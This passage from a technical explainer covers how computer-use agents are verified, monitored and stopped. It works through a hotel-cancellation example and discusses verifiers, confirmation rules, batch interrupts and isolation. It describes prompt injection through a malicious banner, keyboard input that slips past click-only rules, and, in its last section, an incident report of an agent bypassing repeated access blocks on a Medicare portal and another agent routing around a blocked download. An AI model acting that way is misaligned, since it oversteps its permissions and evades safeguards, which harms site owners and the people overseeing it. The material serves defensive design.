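VeriCUA accepted about half as many failures as either alternative, partly because Sun and colleagues count its abstentions as rejections. Judging from the published percentages, it abstained on about 37 of the 201 failed runs and wrongly accepted 28. Without the abstentions, it accepted 28 of 164, or 17%, which is still clearly lower than the rate for either alternative. It also abstained on about 42 successful runs, which somebody would have to check another way.

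The benchmark's checker makes mistakes as well. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of the 28 runs counted as wrongly accepted had actually succeeded. That would lower VeriCUA's false-positive rate to about 5%, but they don't give corrected figures for the other two verifiers, so the size of VeriCUA's lead is unclear.

The script did only slightly better than the screenshot, even though it could read saved data. The model wrote the script without first inspecting the application, and the script ran only once, so it could look in the wrong place and miss the right record.

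In a separate test on Android phones, VeriCUA confirmed 19 of 33 successful runs when it could see only the screen, and 29 when it could also read files and databases. The number of failed runs it wrongly accepted stayed at three of 41, perhaps because it had abstained whenever the screen alone left room for doubt.

In one of the phone tasks, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three. Both simpler verifiers accepted the run. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store and identified them as new because the harness had saved a record of the storage before the run. A hotel verifier needs the same kind of record to detect that the agent has cancelled both bookings.

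On Android, a pass took about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for the generated script. VeriCUA also had full access to a machine the researchers controlled, whereas the traveller's hotel won't let a verifier query its database directly.

### Judging a run from its recording

For most public websites, the verifier has to rely on the recording and whatever the site shows its users. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft built for this situation.

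It works through a finished run as follows:

1. A model writes a list of scoring criteria from the request alone, before it has seen what the agent did.
2. It scores the criteria from the agent's actions and text.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and extracts evidence from the most relevant ones.
4. It scores the criteria again with that evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
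5. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Writing the criteria first prevents the model from fitting them to the agent's behaviour. Sorting the screenshots makes the model less likely to overlook a crucial one in the middle of a long run. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed more than 60 model calls, many of which can run at the same time.

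The verifier gives two results, a process score and an outcome. The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, and measures how well the agent worked under the circumstances. The outcome is either success or failure. If the hotel's site is down and the agent says so, it can get full marks for process even though the outcome is a failure. If the agent ignores the dates and presses the wrong button, the outcome is a failure and it also loses process points.

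Whether runs are judged by process or by outcome makes a large difference to reported results. On one set of web tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 63.5% of runs by process, with a pass mark of 0.8, and in 39.9% by outcome. A developer needs the process figure to improve the agent, but a traveller wants to know the outcome figure.

To see whether people agree with the verifier, Rosset and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

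κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On 140 runs labelled by experts inside Microsoft, the Universal Verifier's outcome judgments agreed with the labels with a kappa of 0.64. It accepted only 1% of the runs that people considered failures but rejected 32% of those they considered successes. Two older verifiers, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, accepted 45% and 22% of the failures. With the same model as the Universal Verifier, they accepted only 10% and 7% of the failures but rejected 44% and 57% of the successes. The improvement therefore comes partly from the new design and partly from a better model.

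Rosset and colleagues also claim, on weaker evidence, that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Outside annotators judged 106 other runs twice, first on their own and then after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The headline kappa of 0.58 uses the second set of judgments. On the first set, kappa was 0.39, with 79% agreement where chance alone would give about 66%. Before seeing the verdict, pairs of annotators agreed with each other noticeably more than the verifier agreed with them, with a kappa of 0.57.

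This may be because the verifier caught errors that the annotators had missed. Annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments after seeing its reasons, 31 of them from success to failure. One had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche because the agent set all the right filters, then saw that a cheaper car was still in the list. The annotator concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step." But people may also defer too easily to software that sounds confident, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

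Earlier judges often accepted failed runs. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web runs labelled by experts, tested a range of models as judges, and at most 70% of the runs that any model accepted were real successes. Only about 27% of all the runs had succeeded, so even these judges were far better than accepting everything. The expert labels are also open to dispute. One of the Microsoft study's annotators re-examined 30 runs labelled as successes and considered eight of them failures. In one of the eight, the task asked for a desktop screenshot and the agent picked a screenshot of a mobile page, which a lenient judge might have let pass.

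Better models may make some of these procedures unnecessary. On OSReward, a collection of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, Sun and colleagues report 87.2% accuracy for VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash and 89.7% for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. On the hardest 284 runs, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and Opus 69.7%. Neither a stronger model nor a longer procedure can supply decisive evidence that is missing from the recording.

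### The signals each design supplies

How an agent perceives and acts affects what a monitor or verifier has to work with:

| Design | Signals during the run | Evidence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshots and clicks | Changes on the screen, repeated clicks, timing, tokens and model text | The stored pictures and a new screenshot |
| Page structure | Changes in the listing, errors for missing or blocked elements, timing, tokens and model text | The stored listings, a new listing and, if the developer allows it, the browser's network requests |
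| Scripts | Printed output and errors, with few steps in between | The script, its output and whatever it read back |
| Service calls | The reply or error code from each call | A second call that reads the saved record |

Three of CURA's six signals need screenshots, and a fourth partly uses them. A developer whose agent works from text could have the browser take screenshots just for the monitor, or measure changes in the listing instead. Kumar and colleagues tested neither option, and such a monitor would need its own thresholds.

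A running sum is also less useful when there are few steps to score. If one script or service call replaces 17 clicks, the monitor gets one score instead of 17, which weakens monitoring during the run. But a service call gives the verifier a booking number and the hotel's reply.

Accessibility trees help verifiers that work from recordings reach a conclusion, but they don't replace screenshots. In a test on recorded runs from the WebArena benchmark, VeriCUA could settle 33% of cases from screenshots alone, 75% from screenshots and trees together, and 85% from trees alone. It made a quick overall judgment on the rest. Its overall accuracy was 80.0% with screenshots alone, 80.0% with both, and 76.7% with trees alone.

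### A cancellation that the hotel didn't save

Suppose the agent does everything right and the page shows April as "Cancelled", but the request to the hotel's server fails. The agent will honestly report success even though the cancellation didn't go through.

The run is short and smooth, so CURA would almost certainly not flag it. ProjGuard would find nothing unsafe in the agent's text. A model judging the final screenshot would find a cancelled booking, and so would the Universal Verifier, because every picture in the recording supports the agent's claim. The page's accessibility tree probably contains "Cancelled" too. Adding more of these checks wouldn't help much, since they all depend on the same misleading page.

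The browser's list of network requests might show the failed request, if the harness records it. Reloading the bookings page is a better test, because the site would normally fetch the list from the server again. A separate call to `list_bookings` is the best test, because it doesn't depend on the page. A confirmation email from the hotel is useful evidence that the booking was cancelled, but a missing one proves little, because emails can be late.

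The verifier should save the list of bookings before the run and compare it with the list afterwards:

| Active bookings after the run | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| March only | The agent cancelled April as requested |
| March and April | The hotel hasn't saved a cancellation |
| April only | The agent cancelled the wrong booking |
| Neither | The agent cancelled both |
| The list isn't available | No verdict |

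An ordinary program can make this comparison, and it covers the wrong row and the abandoned dialog as well as the failed request. If both bookings are still active, the program should wait briefly and read the list again, because the hotel may take a moment to process the cancellation.

The program has to identify the April booking by its number or dates. If a model decides after the run which booking "the second booking" meant, it may make the same mistake as the agent and approve the wrong cancellation. The harness could avoid this by having the traveller confirm "18–20 April" at the start and storing the booking number with the request.

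If the verifier can't read the hotel's record, it should report that the page shows a cancellation but that nobody has confirmed it. The traveller can then phone the hotel while there is still time to cancel.

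## Can a run be limited or stopped before it does harm?

A verifier that finds the March booking missing can report the mistake, but only after the hotel has processed the cancellation. To prevent the mistake, some part of the system has to block the click that confirms the cancellation, whatever the model requests. Whether this works depends on which part enforces the limit, and on whether that part can recognise a harmful action before it runs.

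### Limits in the model, the harness and the operating system

Suppose the traveller wants the agent to cancel one booking at most, and to ask first. The developer could write this into the model's instructions, program it into the harness, or restrict the machine and account that the agent uses:

| | In the model | In the harness | In the operating system, the network or the hotel's server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
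| Before an action | An instruction to ask before cancelling anything | A hold on any click that confirms a cancellation | An account without the right to cancel bookings |
| During a run | A message telling the model to stop | A refusal to carry out the next action | Ending the browser's process or cutting its connection |
| Around the run | An instruction to stay on the hotel's website | A list of permitted sites | A firewall that blocks every other site |

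Asking the model to stop or stay within limits is the weakest option because it works only if the model complies. The model reads a "stop" message only when the harness next contacts it, and by then the harness may have finished a batch of clicks. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, such as text on a page, even when they conflict with the developer's instructions. Over a long run, the model may also lose track of an instruction. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep making progress after silently dropping a constraint such as "draft, do not send".

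A harness that refuses the next action has none of these problems, because it won't carry out a click no matter how many times the model requests it.

It is still useful to instruct the model as well, because instructions can cover risks that nobody wrote a rule for. If the hotel labels the button that gives up a refund "OK", a rule that looks for the word "cancel" will miss it, but a model that has read the paragraph above the button may stop and ask. It makes little sense, though, to rely on instructions alone for risks the developer already knows about.

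Chen and colleagues also consider when a problem enters the system. Their framework divides an agent into three layers (perception, decision and execution) and its life into four stages (creation, deployment, operation and maintenance). They argue that the best control is usually the earliest one that addresses the cause.

In one example, a user asks an agent to download one invoice from a customer portal. A malicious banner contains an instruction to export the full session history, and the agent has broad permission to upload files without approval. The failure appears while the agent is running, but the developer granted the upload permission at deployment. Removing that permission would have prevented the export even if the model had been deceived by the banner.

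For oversight during a run, the framework recommends five mechanisms:

- **Plan preview.** The user sees the intended steps before the agent does anything consequential.
- **Step confirmation.** The agent waits for approval of an irreversible or ambiguous action.
- **Interrupt, pause or takeover.** A person can halt the run while the situation is changing.
- **Action explanation.** The agent gives its reason for the next step.
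- **Reversible-action preference.** The agent chooses drafts, trial runs or a recycle bin where the task allows it.

The amount of oversight should depend on how much damage an action could do. Reading the bookings page may need only a log and a check afterwards, while a deletion or payment needs a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. This is sensible advice, but the paper is a survey with no measurements of its own, so a developer can't learn from it how much harm each mechanism prevents.

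### Asking before the irreversible step

A plan preview would show if an agent had completely misunderstood the task. It probably wouldn't show that the agent was going to select the wrong row, because the plan would be "find the second booking and cancel it" either way. The preview is more useful if it includes limits that the harness can enforce, such as "one cancellation, booking H-4821, on the hotel's website only".

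OpenAI tells developers to have the agent do all the safe work first and ask for approval just before the risky action. In the hotel task, the agent would ask while the dialog is open and the traveller can see the dates and the fee. If it asked at the start, the traveller would be approving a fee that neither of them had seen. The agent may group several imminent actions into one question, but only if each is well defined.

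OpenAI's advice sets three levels of user involvement. The user must take over for the final step of a password change or to get past a browser's security warning. The agent must ask every time before it deletes data, confirms a payment, installs new software or sends something on the user's behalf. Permission in the original request can be enough for other actions, such as logging in to a site the user named, uploading a file, or accepting a website's "are you sure?" warning.

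The hotel's dialog could belong to either of the last two levels, because it is an "are you sure?" warning whose button also submits a cancellation on the traveller's behalf. If developers rely only on the wording OpenAI offers for pasting into the agent's instructions, the model has to decide which level applies.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well its models follow confirmation rules during computer use. OpenAI puts the rules in the system message (standing instructions sent with every request), so the scores measure whether the model complies, not whether the harness blocks an action. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also reports the results for the older models.

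| Type of action | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial transaction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes communication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| General confirmation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

These scores are high and have hardly changed over several generations of models. OpenAI doesn't say how many test cases it used, so differences of one or two hundredths may be noise.

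A score of 0.93 can still mean frequent misses in long tasks. If the score is the share of cases in which the model asks when it should, and the cases are independent, an agent facing ten such cases has a 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52% chance of failing to ask at least once. At 0.98, the chance is 18%. Test cases may be harder than ordinary use, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

The scores also don't measure how much harm confirmations prevent. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with and without confirmations, and recording how often people approve a wrong action. OpenAI doesn't report how often the models ask for confirmation unnecessarily, and its results on confirmations include no test of permitted-site lists.

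Another test in the GPT-5.6 card gives some reason not to rely on the model's restraint. It measures whether a model can do its work without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, after OpenAI replaced extra-cautious prompts with training. The two models tied at 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 does, though rarely. Both results concern whether a model can be relied on to hold back, though neither is about clicking in a browser.

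### Recognising a dangerous click

A harness can enforce "cancel April and nothing else" only if it can tell which action would break the rule. The same cancellation might arrive in any of these forms:

```
left_click (640, 412)
left_click button "Cancel booking" in "18–20 April"
cancel_booking({"booking_id": "H-4821"})
```

The harness can compare the second and third lines with the rule directly, but the first contains nothing to compare. The vendors' sample checks don't help here, because they test only whether the point is on the screen. Anthropic's sample rejects a click outside the display. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, which documents OpenAI's 2025 preview tool, includes sample code that moves such a click to the nearest edge of the window, where it could hit something else.

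People who prefer screenshot agents have a good reply, which is that the harness can look up the element under the pointer:

1. It converts the model's coordinates to a position on the real page.
2. It asks the browser which element is on top at that position. Browsers have a function for this, `elementFromPoint`, and desktop accessibility interfaces have equivalents.
3. It finds the button that contains this element, then the list item that contains the button, and reads the dates.
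4. It compares the dates with the rule just before clicking.

OpenAI's parcel sample already works in a similar way, blocking clicks outside the bounds of one permitted control. The reply mostly holds for ordinary web pages, where the agent can keep working from pictures while the harness uses the page's structure.

The lookup fails on the same content that page listings miss, such as canvases, remote desktops and pages embedded from other sites. In these cases, it may show only that the click would land somewhere inside a large rectangle. For a dialog's "OK" button, the harness must also read the dialog's text to determine what the button confirms.

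Keyboard input can bypass a rule that covers only clicks. Claude can press Tab four times in one action and then press Return, which may activate the confirming button without giving the harness any coordinates to check. The harness therefore also has to check which element has the keyboard focus. If it can't identify the target of a click or key press, it is safest to hold the action for approval, though in an application drawn on a canvas that could mean asking for approval of nearly every action.

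A rule can also cover the whole task, as the limit of one cancellation does. Chen and colleagues cite VeriSafe Agent, which checks each proposed action on a phone against a formal version of the user's constraints before the action runs.

### Permitted sites and applications

If the list of permitted sites contains only the hotel's website, a planted instruction to post the traveller's address on another site would fail.

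The harness has to apply the list to every page that loads. If it checks only the addresses the model types, the agent can leave the permitted site by clicking a link. An automation library can inspect the browser's requests before they go out, and a firewall can check them outside the browser. Because web traffic is normally encrypted, a firewall can usually read the name of the site but not the page, so it can block other sites but can't allow a site's bookings page while blocking its cancellation page.

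A list of allowed sites limits how far a mistake can spread, but it doesn't prevent the wrong-booking error, because the hotel serves both bookings from one address. The list can also break the page if the developer leaves out a site that supplies the hotel's images or payment form.

Lists of permitted applications have a similar gap. In Cowork, for example, an email link can open a forbidden browser. If an agent can start other programs, the operating system has to enforce the list.

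### OpenAI's safety checks and watch mode

In OpenAI's 2025 preview tool, the company's own service looked for trouble and told the harness about it. Microsoft describes three checks:

- whether the screenshot contained malicious instructions;
- whether the current website was irrelevant to the conversation;
- whether the current website was a sensitive one.

The second and third checks needed the page's address, which the harness didn't have to send. When a check found something, the service returned the model's proposed click with a warning, and wouldn't continue until the harness acknowledged the warning in its next request.

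That request also contained the screenshot taken after the click, so the service could refuse to continue the run but couldn't stop the harness from clicking first. Microsoft's sample code asked the user before acting and ended the run unless the answer was "y". But a developer could have written a harness that acknowledged every warning automatically, and the checks would have blocked nothing.

Microsoft told developers to make sure that a person was actively watching when the model used sensitive sites, which it called "watch mode". It didn't prescribe a method, but suggested collecting signs that the user was engaged with the page. A harness could, for instance, pause when the traveller switched to another tab. This checks that somebody is there, but not that they would notice the wrong dates.

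OpenAI has since replaced the preview tool. The explanatory text of its 2026 guide for the new tool doesn't mention the three checks or watch mode, though the service may still send warnings. OpenAI now expects developers to design their own confirmation policy, restrict sites and actions, and involve a person in purchases, logged-in sessions and anything hard to reverse. Its suggested wording tells the model to stop and ask the user if a page contains suspicious instructions. More of the protection now depends on the model's judgment and on harnesses that developers build.

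Anthropic's service also scans screenshots for planted instructions. When it finds a likely one, it steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. The detection happens outside the model, but Claude still decides what to do.

The preview tool returned only one action at a time, so a harness could easily stop the run after any action. OpenAI's new tool returns a list of actions, which makes it harder to stop between them.

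### Stopping inside a batch

Suppose the model picks the wrong row and requests six actions in one reply. The timings below are invented, with half a second for each click:

| Starts at | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 s | 1. Click "Cancel booking" for March | The dialog opens |
| 0.5 s | 2. Wait two seconds | "Cancel 14–16 March?" stays on the screen |
| 2.5 s | 3. Click "Yes, cancel" | The hotel cancels March |
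| 3.0 s | 4. Wait two seconds | The page updates |
| 5.0 s | 5. Click "Back to bookings" | The list opens |
| 5.5 s | 6. Take a screenshot | The model can now see the result |

The traveller reads the dialog and presses a stop button at 1.5 seconds. What happens next depends on when the harness checks the button:

| The harness checks for a stop | The run halts | March booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
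| Only before it contacts the model again | After action 6 | Cancelled |
| Before each action | At 2.5 s, before action 3 | Kept |
| Before each action and during waits | At about 1.5 s | Kept |

In the first case, the harness carried out the confirming click a second after the traveller pressed the button. The button still appears to work, because the agent does nothing more after the batch.

The traveller also needed the two-second wait. Without it, the second click would follow the first by half a second, and nobody can read a dialog and press a button that quickly. An approval hold works at any speed because the harness waits for the person. A harness can do both in one loop:

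```
for action in batch:
    if stop_requested():
        break
    if needs_approval(action) and not user_approves(action):
        break
    run(action)
```

Anthropic's sample loop resembles this but has neither check.

A single action can also take a long time. In Anthropic's toolset, Claude can wait or hold down a key for up to 300 seconds, or press a key 100 times. If the harness checks for a stop request only between actions, the traveller might wait five minutes for the stop to take effect. The harness should instead interrupt the action and release any key or mouse button the agent was holding.

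The stop must then remain in force, and only a person should be able to restart the run. Anthropic's format requires a result for every action in the batch, including those the harness skipped, and Claude uses these results to make a new plan. If the harness cleared the stop at the end of the batch and sent the results back, Claude might treat the skipped click as an obstacle and request it again.

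A script is harder to stop. The harness can end the script's process, but unless the script kept a log, it may be unclear how far it got. The harness has even less control over a service call, because the hotel decides what to do with a request once it arrives. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally. Clicks and key presses are easy to interrupt, while programmed actions are easier to record but often harder to reverse. Scripts and service calls therefore have to be approved before they start.

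Asking the agent to undo its changes after a stop is also risky. In a test of long file-editing runs, OpenAI's models had to reverse their own changes and leave the user's alone. GPT-5.5 reversed its own changes perfectly in 52% of cases, up from 18% for GPT-5.4, but that would still be a poor basis for letting an agent act first and undo later.

### What an error can reach

Isolation limits the damage when every other control has failed. It does so by keeping things out of the agent's reach, and the usual arrangements differ a good deal in what they keep out:

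| Where the agent works | What an error can reach | What the arrangement protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own desktop | Open applications, the user's files and every logged-in account | Very little |
| A separate browser profile | Accounts the user signs in to in that profile | Logins in the user's normal profile, if the agent can't leave the browser |
| A separate desktop session | The files of the agent's own account, plus any folders the user shares | The user's open windows and other files |
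| A container | Files and connections the developer adds, and any site the network allows | The rest of the machine, although both share one operating-system kernel |
| A virtual machine | Its own disk, any shared folders, and any site the network allows | The rest of the machine, with a stronger boundary because it runs its own kernel |

In all five, an agent signed in to the hotel can cancel the March booking. Isolation protects the traveller's files and other accounts from the agent, but the agent needs access to the hotel account to do the job.

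Developers often weaken the boundary when they make the environment convenient to use. OpenAI's example container publishes the port for a VNC viewer so that a person can watch and control the desktop. With Docker's usual settings, this also opens the port to other machines on the network, so the developer needs a password or a firewall. The host's environment variables can also leak, and they often contain access keys, so OpenAI recommends starting the browser without them. It also recommends disabling extensions and access to local files where possible.

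Credentials need their own limits. Anthropic tells developers to put the username and password in the prompt if Claude has to log in, and warns that a planted instruction can do more harm if it succeeds while Claude is logged in. Even if a person signs in instead, the agent can then do whatever the account permits. An account that could view all bookings but cancel only H-4821 would be much safer, if the hotel offered one. The harness should at least end the session after the task, since the next run could otherwise use the open login and may have nothing to do with the hotel.

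A container or virtual machine mainly protects the people who run the agent. It does little to protect the owners of other websites unless the developer restricts the agent's outgoing connections.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, records that the agent bypassed repeated access blocks, reached public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Investigators had found no sign that it accessed personal records.

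The response was slow at almost every stage:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the access while reviewing its models' behaviour | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber-security agency | 89 |
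| 22 September | OpenAI and Services Australia have their first technical discussion | 96 |

The first four dates come from TechRadar and the last from Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why Australian government systems had also failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

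OpenAI evidently kept enough of a record to discover the access, but discovering it after 54 days was too late to stop it. Albanese criticised the further 30-day delay between discovery and notification. Faster notification would have let Services Australia secure the portal sooner, but it wouldn't have prevented the access.

None of these reports says whether the agent used a browser, scripts or direct requests, and TechRadar notes that the technical method isn't public. So we can't tell which design failed, or whether anyone could have seen the access on a display.

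A list of permitted websites might not have helped, because a portal with statistics on medicines is an obvious site to allow for research on medicine spending. The repeated blocks look like a better warning sign. If the harness can detect refusals, it could pause the run after a site has refused access twice, until a person decides whether the agent should continue. This would sometimes interrupt harmless research, since sites block automated visitors for many reasons.

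A more exact list of allowed addresses might have helped in a related case. Diario TI describes an investigation by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found that another agent couldn't download a public file from the main website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then got the file from a server the institute used for testing. If that server had its own address, a list naming only the main site would have blocked the download, but a rule allowing every address under the institute's domain might not have.
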